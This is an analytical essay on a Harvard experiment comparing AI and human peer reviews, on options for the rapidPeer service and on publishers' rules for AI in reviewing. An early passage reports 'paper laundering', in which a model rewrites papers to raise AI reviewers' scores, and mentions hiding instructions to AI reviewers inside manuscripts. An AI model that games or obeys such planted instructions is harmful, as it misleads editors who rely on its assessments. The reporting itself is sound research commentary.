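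The other warning, in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, appeared in June on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Its author, who signs as Jessica, separates two kinds of automated check. Some look for basic violations, such as plagiarism, invented references or missing data, and are fairly uncontroversial. Others use signs of good practice, such as preregistration or robustness tests, to judge whether the science is good. She argues that no small, stable set of signs can show this, and that authors will produce whatever signs a journal rewards.

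Baumann and colleagues showed how little effort this can take. They gave a language model the source file of a paper and an AI review of it, and had the model rewrite the paper with no human involvement. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. The researchers call this "paper laundering" because the rewriting was meant to change the presentation and not the science. Unlike hiding instructions to the AI reviewer in the text, it breaks no conference rule. The rewritten papers also became 6.5 percent more similar to one another.

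Under King and Worthington's proposal, authors are supposed to revise until the AI review contains few criticisms, so laundering would be hard to tell from the intended use. An author who thinks about each criticism and an author who hands the review to a model could submit equally polished papers. The editor would not necessarily be able to tell them apart by using a private prompt, because the AI reviewers in the experiment responded to style in general, not to the wording of a particular prompt.

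Baumann and colleagues conclude that journals shouldn't automate reviews until the reviews resist this kind of gaming. In her post on Gelman's blog, Jessica rejects that standard as impossible, since authors can game any automated rule that decides which papers get attention. Authors game human reviewers too, for example by citing their likely reviewers. Jessica wants developers of AI review tools to state the assumptions about good science behind each check, so that researchers can debate them. Publishing the review prompt would partly do this, because authors could at least read what the journal rewards. It would improve on the private preferences of three anonymous reviewers if the journal also explained why it chose those checks and was willing to change them.

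### Responses in November

The most enthusiastic reaction came early, from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. According to 新智元, he shared the study as soon as he had read it and urged academics to work out quickly how research should change along with AI. Turner reached a similar conclusion. Neither endorsed ending human review, and most of the later commentary was about AI in research more generally.

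Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, argued on 5 November that AI involvement is very weak evidence of whether research is good. He was answering an essay in *The Atlantic* by Anna Wexler, who worried that fluent AI writing was making it hard for journals to tell rigorous scholarship from imitation. Bresnahan wants to know what the researchers tested, whether the evidence supports their conclusions, whether others can reproduce the work, and whether the authors understand it and take responsibility for it. Applied to reviews, the first three standards support judging an AI review by whether its criticisms are right. The last is harder to meet because a model can't take responsibility for a review, so an author or editor who relies on an AI review has to take responsibility for it.

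On 16 November, Kelkar (2026) was much gloomier in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*. An anonymous author had used two AI agents, one based on Claude and one on ChatGPT, to repeat analyses by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and a third to check the results. The author reported several problems but shared no data or code. The economist Tyler Cowen publicised the audit shortly before the American midterm elections, and Zucman called this a hit job. Kelkar, a colleague of Saez and Zucman at Berkeley, expects that unless scientific publishing changes fundamentally, AI-driven review will produce more controversy than understanding and reduce public trust in science.

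Unlike the audit, a rapidPeer review gives authors criticism in private, before publication, and they can discard whatever is wrong. Saez and Zucman had to respond in public, during an election campaign, to an anonymous critic whose work nobody could check. A human critic could also have published an anonymous audit that nobody could check, and publishing the code would have fixed the most serious problem by letting others check the work. But AI makes such audits cheap enough for anyone to run on any paper, so authors have more reason than before to find the faults in their work first.

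## What the result means for rapidPeer

In early November, King told Jones that he and Worthington had expected to find "good justification for human reviewing" in the study, and therefore for rapidPeer, which he called "a beloved organization". They did not find it, and he concluded that "we're going to have to pivot what the organization does".

King and Worthington put it more mildly in the paper, where they say only that they had expected a partial win for AI. The two statements are compatible, because rapidPeer would have had a good reason to keep paying people if AI had won on sources and figures while people won on theory and framing. The line above Jones's original article goes further than either statement by claiming that King "set out to prove the value of human reviews", which is different from expecting a result. Both statements also date from after the experiment, so neither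 is a forecast that the researchers recorded in advance.

### Publishing a result against one's own service

The result makes King and Worthington more believable in one respect. They run rapidPeer and had a motive to report that its reviewers beat AI, but they reported the opposite. Researchers also tend to check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, which may partly explain why the paper has so many robustness checks.

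But the researchers' candour doesn't fix a flaw in the design. If GPT-5.5 is biased towards the kinds of criticism that Claude makes, Claude would have won just as often whatever result the researchers hoped for, and the three editors would still not have read the papers. Erz praises the researchers' integrity but calls their methodology flawed.

The result may not have been entirely against the researchers' interests. A striking result about AI attracts far more attention than a finding that good reviewers do good work, and if IQSS starts to offer AI reviews, the study will also advertise them. There is no sign that either possibility influenced the work.

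### No announced change so far

IQSS had not announced any change to rapidPeer by early December 2026. In August, two months before the study came out, rapidPeer was advertising reviews by human experts. Jones wrote that the finding put the service's future in doubt, but King spoke only of changing the service.

Reaching more researchers is a better reason to change than saving money. The savings would be small, since all 134 human reviews in the study would have cost $67,000, or about $9,000 a year, at $500 each, the typical price per submission at Washington University in 2023. But the Magaros' gift can pay for only a limited number of human reviews, while AAAI-26 produced its AI reviews for under a dollar per paper. At that price, every social scientist at the three universities could have one for every draft. The aim of rapidPeer's *Roadmap*, an earlier plan for the service, was to speed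 up good research "across Harvard and the world". rapidPeer can't do much towards that if it handles fewer than twenty papers a year.

### Why a losing review can still be useful

The experiment did not measure how much a human review adds once the author has an AI review, and rapidPeer needs to know this to decide whether to keep its reviewers.

Suppose a draft has 20 real faults. An AI review finds 12 of them and a human review finds 7, so a judge who counts faults will prefer the AI review. But the human review includes three faults that the AI review missed, so the author now knows about 15. If the author had instead asked for a second AI review, and it also found 12 faults but 10 of them were already in the first, the author would know about 14.

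| Review the author gets after the first AI review | Faults found | Already in the first AI review | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Second AI review | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The second AI review beats the human review by 12 to 7, yet it helps this author less. AI would still win all 134 comparisons in the Harvard study if this happened with every paper. With other numbers, the human review would be the worse choice. For example, if six of the seven faults it lists were also in the first AI review, it would add only one.

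The data from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate for real reviews. Their human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average, and a single AI review recovered 27.1 percent of a human reviewer's criticisms. Suppose that 42 percent of the rest were correct, highly significant and well supported, which is midway between the rates for the best and worst human reviewers. The human review would then add:

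8.8 × (1 − 0.271) × 0.42 = 2.7 good criticisms

An AI review in the study made 4.2 criticisms on average. The 21 percent overlap between AI reviews is the share of all possible pairs of criticisms that matched, so each criticism in one AI review had about 0.21 × 4.2 = 0.9 matches in another. A second AI review would therefore probably repeat most of the first. If four fifths of its criticisms were repeats and a little over half of the new ones were good, it would add fewer than 0.5 good criticisms. Even if only half were repeats, it would add about 1.2.

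The figure of 2.7 is probably too high for rapidPeer today. Reviewers may agree more often about serious faults than small ones. If so, the criticisms that only a human makes would be less serious than average. A current model, without the study's limit of five criticisms per paper, would also leave less for a person to find.

### The price of an extra fault

If a human review costs $500 and finds three extra faults, the author's university pays about $167 for each. ResearchHub's *Peer Review Program Guidelines* set a lower fee of $150, paid in the platform's own digital currency, for each of the two best reviews of a paper. At that fee, each extra fault would cost $50, not counting the work of finding and checking the reviewers.

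A second AI review costs so little that the author might as well have it too. In the invented example, it adds two faults, bringing the AI total to 14. Those two may be among the three that only the human reviewer had found, so the human review now adds between one and three. In the worst case, the university pays $500 for a human review that adds one fault.

That is a lot to pay to learn that a figure is unclear, but very little to learn that a survey of 5,000 people can't answer its question. Journals also rarely give a rejected paper a second chance. As Stephen Chaudoin says on rapidPeer's website, "You only get so many bites of the apple with journals". It is therefore worth paying to find a fault that would lead the best journal in the field to reject the paper.

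### Four ways the service could change

King has not described a plan, so the following options are analysis and not a report of what IQSS intends.

The simplest option would be to offer only AI reviews. Authors would get a review the same day and could get another after every revision. Andrew Reeves of Washington University values rapidPeer because it gives researchers feedback before the manuscript is complete, and a model can give that feedback at any hour. The *Roadmap* also aimed to make researchers less apprehensive about showing unfinished work, and some would probably rather show a rough draft to a model than to an expert in their field.

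However, authors don't need rapidPeer for this. Turner has told his readers how to get an AI review, and Kim and colleagues have released an open-source service, CMU Paper Reviewer, that gives authors feedback before submission. They report that its criticisms scored 95.5 percent for quality, compared with 59.8 and 57.6 percent for two other tools. The scientists in their main study passed only 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms, so the higher score may come from an easier test. IQSS could still offer a well-tested prompt and a contract that keeps drafts private. But an acknowledgement of rapidPeer in a paper would lose most of its value, because an editor would learn little from a report that any author can generate in minutes.

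rapidPeer could instead give every author an AI review first and send the revised draft to a person. The author would add the missing robustness check before the reviewer saw the paper, and the reviewer could spend the time on harder problems. This would cost barely more than the present service, though the author would have to revise before the 30 days began. The reviewer's instructions would have to change. The service now asks for comprehensive comments, which is sensible if nobody else is going to read the draft. After an AI review, it should ask for whatever the AI missed or got wrong. Reviewers could write down their own thoughts before opening the AI review, so that it didn't steer their reading. Paying them for each new criticism would be a mistake, because they would have a reason to invent small ones.

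rapidPeer could also keep human reviewers for some submissions. The case is strongest for pre-registration plans, because their authors can still fix the design. King and Worthington compared reviews of papers, so their results don't directly cover these plans, or the grant and book proposals that rapidPeer accepts. There is also a case for keeping human reviewers for qualitative research if, as critics say, the sample contained little of it. The same is true for junior researchers, who often have fewer colleagues to ask for a second opinion.

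The weakest option is to have people check AI reviews before authors receive them. This would be easy to start, since rapidPeer already has PhDs on staff who, according to King and Worthington, have judged the quality of its human reviews. But they would find little to remove, because the matched AI reviews contained fewer than one false claim for every two reviews, and authors can catch most of those themselves. Checking also wouldn't add any faults to the 12 in the invented example. A checker from the author's own field could do more, by removing criticisms that misunderstand what is normal in that field. But the service would then be paying an expert to read the paper, so it might as well ask for the expert's own comments.

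For now, an AI review followed by an optional human review looks like the best choice. It keeps the paid expert, the unusual part of rapidPeer, and would soon show how many authors still want a human review.

### What rapidPeer could measure

The researchers already have much of the material they need. They could take the separate claims from the accuracy test, pick out the criticisms that only the human reviewer made, and ask recent papers' authors to judge them. The ten papers with two human reviews would also show whether a second human review adds more to the first than an AI review does.

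rapidPeer could run a trial on new submissions in which two AI models and a person all review the same draft. The author would receive their criticisms as a single shuffled list, written in one style, with no sign of who made which. For each criticism, the author would answer the questions about correctness, significance and evidence that Kim and colleagues asked their scientists. The author could also say whether they already knew about the problem. rapidPeer already surveys its authors, so it could add these questions to the existing questionnaire. Authors may dismiss a criticism that would take months to address, so an outside expert should also rate some of the lists.

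Twenty papers might be enough, which is a little over a year's submissions. If a human review adds three good criticisms on average, with a standard deviation of two, the 95 percent interval for the average would run from about 2.1 to 3.9. That would be precise enough to tell a useful reviewer from one who adds almost nothing.

Learning whether human reviews help authors get published would take far longer. Even if adding one raised a paper's chance of acceptance at its first journal from 30 to 50 percent, which would be a very large effect, a randomised trial would need about 93 papers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. At its past rate, rapidPeer would need more than ten years to collect them. Working with another organisation would shorten the wait. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, is planning its own trials of how well people and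 AI can evaluate papers together, according to *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*.

rapidPeer could measure how much authors value a human review by offering them one after they have read the AI review. Everyone who accepted would wait a month for it, and some, chosen at random, would also have to pay $100 or $300 from their research funds. The share who accepted at each price would show how much authors expected a person to add. Asking them again after they had read the human review would show whether they still thought it was worth the wait and any fee. If few authors accepted even a free review, rapidPeer would have little reason to keep paying reviewers.

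## What publishers, journals and conferences allow and have tried

By early December 2026, no publisher, journal or editors' body appeared to have responded publicly to the Harvard study. Springer Nature, one of the largest academic publishers, published two pieces that might look like replies. On 26 October, four days after the date on the study's first version, *Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience* (2026) announced an AI assistant for reviewers. The press release doesn't mention the study, and the two companies were already testing a prototype, so they must have planned the project earlier. On 16 November, Dhand argued in *Can peer review keep up with a research world*, a post on Springer Nature's site, that peer review is in "transition" and not in "crisis". The post grew out of a discussion at the Hamburg Science Summit and gives the view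 of a company that earns its money from peer-reviewed journals.

Six weeks is a short time for large organisations to respond to a working paper, so their silence doesn't show whether they agree. For now, their existing rules on AI determine how much of King and Worthington's proposal a journal could try.

### What reviewers may do

Publishers give authors much more freedom to use AI than they give reviewers. Hoch (2025), head of publication ethics at the non-profit publisher PLOS, described the usual arrangement in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* in September 2025. Authors may generally use AI to prepare a paper, with some caveats. Hoch bases this on a position statement by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers. That statement concerns authorship, so it doesn't settle what reviewers may do.

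Many journals forbid reviewers and editors to upload any part of a submission to an AI tool. According to Hoch, *Science* banned generative AI from peer review altogether, while PLOS and Wiley let reviewers use it for a few tasks, such as translating or editing their own comments.

Elsevier and Springer Nature have both updated their rules since then. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, presented Elsevier's new policies on 18 August as a way to support responsible use while protecting trust. The next day, Panda (2026), in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, told reviewers that the policies allow some AI use. Panda's example is a reviewer who has read the paper, drafted an assessment and wonders whether AI could make the comments clearer. That is a much smaller job than Claude's in the Harvard experiment. According to an undated summary by the recruitment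 site Academic Jobs, Elsevier tells reviewers not to put any part of a manuscript into an AI tool. Elsevier gives the same instruction to people who review its books, in *The use of generative AI and AI-assisted technologies in the review process*.

Springer Nature's August rules, *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026), sort AI uses by risk rather than by type of tool, and apply the same framework to authors, reviewers and editors. The publisher expects people to declare their AI use and bars anyone from sharing manuscripts or review reports with "unsecured or public AI systems". In its earlier guidance, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, it told editors and reviewers not to upload manuscripts into generative AI tools at all, whereas the newer wording leaves room for secure tools.

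In *AIRA Review Guide handling editors*, the open-access publisher Frontiers forbids editors to share manuscripts or reports with outside AI tools and directs them to its own assistant, which runs in a closed system.

| Publisher or journal | What reviewers may do with AI | Date of source |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Some uses in peer review | August 2026 |
| Springer Nature | Uses that pass a risk assessment, but no manuscripts in public or unsecured systems | August 2026 |
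| Wiley | A few uses, such as editing or translating their own comments | September 2025 |
| PLOS | A few uses, such as editing or translating their own comments | September 2025 |
| *Science* | No generative AI | September 2025 |
| Frontiers | Its own closed assistant, but no research content in outside tools | Undated |

The entries for Wiley, PLOS and *Science* all come from Hoch's post, so those publishers may have changed their rules since.

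### Why publishers restrict AI

Confidentiality is the most common reason. A manuscript contains unpublished ideas and data, and sometimes personal information about patients or interviewees. Authors submit it to a journal only to be considered for publication, and a reviewer has no right to pass it on. If a reviewer pastes it into a public chatbot, the chatbot's owner may store the text or train a later model on it. Hoch worries that such training could affect what other users receive.

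This argument is about where the text goes, not how well AI reviews papers, so a better model doesn't weaken it. But a closed system greatly weakens it, because the manuscript stays on computers the publisher controls. Hoch uses this distinction to explain why journals can test AI themselves while forbidding reviewers to use it, and admits this may look hypocritical.

Responsibility is the other usual reason. *AI use by peer reviewers*, an older Springer Nature statement on one of its journals' websites, holds reviewers accountable for the accuracy of their reports and the views in them, and warns that AI tools can lack recent knowledge and produce false or biased information. The Harvard results weaken this warning, at least for a strong model with web search, because Claude misread papers less often than rapidPeer's experts did. They don't affect reviewers' accountability, because a reviewer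 who signs off on a report without having read the paper can't defend it, even if every sentence in it is true.

Hoch gives two further reasons that would still apply if models improved. Reviewers can pass off a model's work as their own, and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) can use AI to manipulate peer review faster. Both practices depend on secrecy, so they are stronger arguments against hidden AI reviews than against an AI review that a journal generates and labels.

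Publishers also have a commercial interest in banning outside tools and supplying their own, because this gives reviewers a reason to work on their platforms. The policy protects authors' data, which is a sound reason for it whether or not publishers profit, but that doesn't mean their own tools are good.

### Strict journals and permissive conferences

Rules on using AI in peer review differ widely between fields. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) draws on reviewer policies collected in May 2026 from 63 leading conferences in AI and related fields and 48 high-impact medical journals.

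| Policy | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use by reviewers | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| AI reviewing run by the venue itself | 1 | 1 |

Fichtl and colleagues link the medical journals' strictness to the ICMJE's recommendations, which most of these journals follow. Conferences mainly allow help with language, while 15 of the 18 medical journals that allow some uses of AI forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript.

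The survey covers only top-ranked venues and includes no social science journals, where most of rapidPeer's authors presumably hope to publish. It also predates Elsevier's and Springer Nature's August updates. Conferences often revise their instructions from year to year, so the figures for 2026 may not apply in 2027.

The AAAI-26 conference ran its own AI reviewing, and the medical journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* has a programme called AI4TMI. In May 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, began a trial of REVAS, a support tool for reviewers. Fichtl and colleagues describe it as a response to reviewers' use of AI.

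They also tested whether models were ready for the work, using 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5 gave the ICLR papers an average score of 6.8, compared with 4.3 from the human reviewers. Its scores correlated moderately with the human ones (0.62), but it rated accepted papers only 0.87 points above rejected ones, while the humans rated them 1.53 points higher. Two open models barely separated the two groups.

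GPT-5 did better at finding faults. It raised 46 percent of the human reviewers' concerns that a model had classified as essential, and 12 percent of the minor ones. Some of that coverage came from length, since its ICLR reviews were about 3,400 words long and the human ones about 450. After Fichtl and colleagues adjusted for length, GPT-5 covered about as many of a human reviewer's concerns as another human reviewer did.

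These results suggest that conferences should use the model's criticisms and ignore its scores. AAAI-26 took this approach by leaving scores out of its AI reviews. Newer models may score papers better, and a conference could test this on its own past submissions before relying on their scores.

### Seven-day reviews at NEJM AI

*NEJM AI*, a medical journal from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, has tried something close to the editorial half of King and Worthington's proposal. People and AI review selected papers together within seven days. The editors used the latest models available, compared them with human experts, and published the prompts, the models' responses and the successive versions in a supplement. They presented the idea at the Peer Review Congress in Chicago in September 2025 and described the process in an editorial on 26 November, which Scalene (2025)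 summarised.

Almost a year before King asked Jones to imagine a review process of a week and a half, *NEJM AI* had announced a faster one that still involved people. This suggests that a journal can speed up review without dropping human reviewers. Much of the delay in ordinary reviewing comes from finding reviewers and waiting for them to start, and a journal can shorten both for a few papers by asking people its editors know will answer.

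Other journals can learn only so much from this, because the editors selected which papers to speed up, and editors can get some papers reviewed in a week without any AI. To find out how much the models contributed, the journal would have to choose papers for the fast process at random and give some of them equally fast human attention without the AI reports. Even then, a process that works for a handful of important papers might fail for several hundred.

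The published prompts may be useful sooner, because an author could run them on a draft before submitting it, much as King and Worthington want authors to use an official review prompt. Scalene's editor, Chris Leonard, was most impressed by the supplement containing the prompts and thought other *NEJM* journals might adopt the process. Leonard describes himself as largely optimistic about AI-assisted reviewing, and he was guessing at the publisher's plans.

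### Assistants for reviewers and authors

The other publishers' tools help human reviewers and don't produce independent reports. Springer Nature's prototype uses Google DeepMind's Gemini models to help reviewers navigate a manuscript, analyse its text and figures, and notice passages that need closer attention. It runs only on the publisher's private platform, so it complies with the August rule against unsecured systems. It also follows from the older statement, in which Springer Nature asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts while it looked for safe tools to give them.

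Springer Nature sums up its approach as "human first, AI second". Its announcement includes no results. A useful test would compare reviews with and without the assistant and include the problems reviewers missed, because an assistant that points to certain passages may lead a busy reviewer to skip the rest.

Frontiers' assistant includes ready-made prompts that, according to *AIRA Review Guide reviewers*, test the integrity and accuracy of a study. Reviewers can start with these and then ask their own questions. The prompts are another step towards an official review prompt, but the publisher gives them to reviewers after submission. Authors would gain more if they saw the questions before submitting.

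Authors can also use AI tools without a publisher's permission. Buntz (2026), in *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*, reported that Google released a tool on 14 October that checks manuscripts for mathematical errors, gaps in logic and unsupported claims. In pilots, Google had already used it to give feedback on more than 15,000 manuscripts, over a hundred times as many as rapidPeer reviewed in seven years. Springer Nature's assistant draws on the same tool, so an author and a reviewer may soon get similar advice on the same paper, and the reviewer's assistant would add little about faults the author had already fixed.

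### AI-written reviews at Organization Science

While publishers were drafting rules and testing tools, many reviewers had already started using AI on their own. The AI task force of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, measured the effects there and reported them in April in *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). The task force ran the AI detector Pangram on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions and the text of 10,389 reviews received since January 2021. Pangram scores each text from 0, for entirely human writing, to 1, for entirely AI writing.

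The task force reports that submissions have risen by 42 percent since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that AI-written papers account for nearly all of the increase. It compared January 2024 to November 2025 with January 2022 to November 2023. It describes the earlier period as before ChatGPT, although half of it came after. If those dates are correct, the full rise may be larger.

By early 2026, more than 30 percent of reviews contained some AI writing. To measure the effect, the task force compared reviews of the same paper and adjusted for each reviewer's usual habits, so unusual papers or reviewers who always write badly can't explain the differences. Fully AI-written reviews were about as long as human ones but much harder to read, by 2.4 standard deviations. They also focused more on theory and less on data, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

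The AI reviews also varied less than the human ones. The task force counted words related to five topics: theory, contribution, clarity, data and statistical analysis. It then plotted each review by its mix of topics. Reviews with AI scores above 70 percent were closer together than the human reviews, even when the task force compared them with only 118 randomly chosen human reviews.

These measures are crude. The main one, Flesch Reading Ease, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

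206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

"Too few people took part" scores about 100 for readability, and "Participant numbers were insufficient" scores about −30, although they make the same criticism. Advice with a low score can still be right, but authors and editors have to work harder to read it. The topic counts also depend on word choice. The theory list includes "framework" and "mechanism", which a model may use in comments on almost anything, so some of the shift towards theory may be a change in vocabulary.

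The task force found no clear sign that AI reviews changed decisions. It estimated that papers whose reviews were all AI-written had a rejection rate 3 percentage points higher, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 9 points lower to 15 points higher, so a sizeable effect is still possible. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably ignored the AI reviews and relied on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. It's also possible that the AI reviews recommended much the same decisions as human ones.

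The journal responded to the extra submissions by increasing its deputy editors from six to eleven and its senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. At the two hours of reading per paper assumed earlier for the Harvard procedure, 250 manuscripts would take 500 hours, or more than twelve full working weeks. Deputy editors can already reject many weak papers much faster, so the Harvard procedure could take more of their time than it saved, unless the journal used the AI review to decide which papers needed a closer look.

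### Hurried reviewers and careful AI reviews

Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI reviews are neither equal to human reviews nor better. They studied a different use of AI from the Harvard experiment, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. In the Harvard experiment, a strong model had the whole paper and full instructions. At *Organization Science*, nobody knows which model a reviewer used, what the reviewer asked for, or whether the model received the paper. A reviewer might have written three criticisms and asked a chatbot to expand them to two pages.

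Haste probably explains part of the difference. The task force allowed for each reviewer's usual habits, but not for how busy the reviewer was that week. Someone who normally writes their own reviews may turn to AI for an overdue one, or for a paper that bores them. That review would probably have been worse than their others even without AI.

The detector also misses careful use. The task force used AI to outline its own report, find better phrasing and compare it with earlier research, then revised the text heavily. Pangram scored the report at 8.8 percent and classified it as fully human. A reviewer who used a model to look for errors, checked each one and wrote the report by hand would also be classified as human. Reviews with high scores come mostly from people who kept the model's wording, so they are a poor guide to what AI can contribute.

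The *Organization Science* results still give supporters of AI review reason for caution. Many of the reviewers were experts chosen by a respected journal and had access to a good model, but they submitted reports that were hard to read. A good review also depends on the prompt and the effort behind it, and the Harvard experiment fixed both at a high level. The narrower range of topics is consistent with the overlap between AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues found under careful conditions, so better prompts may not fully solve this problem.

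*Organization Science* could test this directly by producing careful AI reviews of manuscripts it has already handled, on a secure system and with the authors' permission. It could then measure these reviews in the same way and ask its editors which reports they would rather have received. If the careful AI reviews were readable and covered data as well as theory, the problem would lie mainly in how reviewers had used AI.

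Bans are unlikely to solve the problem of covert AI use. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, the article from UC Davis, calls such use by reviewers and editors "shadow AI", which is hard for a journal's leaders to observe or measure. A ban is more likely to stop conscientious reviewers, who would probably have used AI well, than reviewers in a hurry. If a journal attached its own AI review to every paper, reviewers would be less tempted to use AI covertly, because they would gain little by submitting what the editor already had.

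The task force also considers bans unrealistic and points out that disclosure doesn't reduce the number of submissions. It would let editors use a detector's score as one warning sign, but not as grounds for automatic rejection. It suggests discussing fees that rise for authors with several papers under review at once, with allowances for those who can't afford them. Such fees would also suit the Harvard procedure, if its speed attracted more submissions.

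### The Harvard proposal under present rules

Most of the steps King and Worthington propose would not violate any publisher's AI policy. Obstacles arise when an editor uses a model or when a paper is published without any outside reviewer.

| Step | Position under current rules |
|---|---|
| The author gets an AI review of their own draft | Generally allowed, sometimes with disclosure |
| The journal publishes a review prompt | The journal's choice |
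| The author submits the AI review and a letter | Needs a new instruction to authors |
| The editor runs a private prompt | Forbidden in public tools by many publishers, possible in a secure one |
| The editor makes the decision | Already normal practice |
| The editor accepts a paper without human reviewers | Needs a change to the journal's peer review policy |

Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* accepts that AI tools, used responsibly, can help researchers gain "critical insights", and Hoch describes similar freedom for authors to use them across publishing. Authors should check whether the journal asks them to declare this help. They could send the AI review and a letter to a journal that hasn't asked for them, but the editor would have no reason to read either.

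An editor needs a secure system to run the private prompt. An editor at a Springer Nature journal who pasted a submission into a public chatbot would break the rules, even to run the prompt that King and Worthington recommend. Frontiers' editors have a closed assistant, and Springer Nature's could get one if the prototype succeeds. Small journals owned by scholarly societies may have to buy access or wait for their publisher to provide it. Springer Nature also requires editorial decisions to reflect the editor's own expert judgement, so an editor could consult the second AI review but not simply follow it.

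Accepting papers without outside reviewers would be the largest change. Rules on AI mostly cover reviewers' conduct, and don't cover a procedure without reviewers. Journals have relied on their editors before. Gartenberg and colleagues note that *Nature* did not require outside review of every article until 1973, and *The Lancet* followed in 1976. But researchers now need publications that their universities count as peer-reviewed. A journal that adopted the whole proposal would have to persuade those universities that an AI review and an editor's decision were enough. Until it did, an author close to a tenure decision would have good reason to submit elsewhere.
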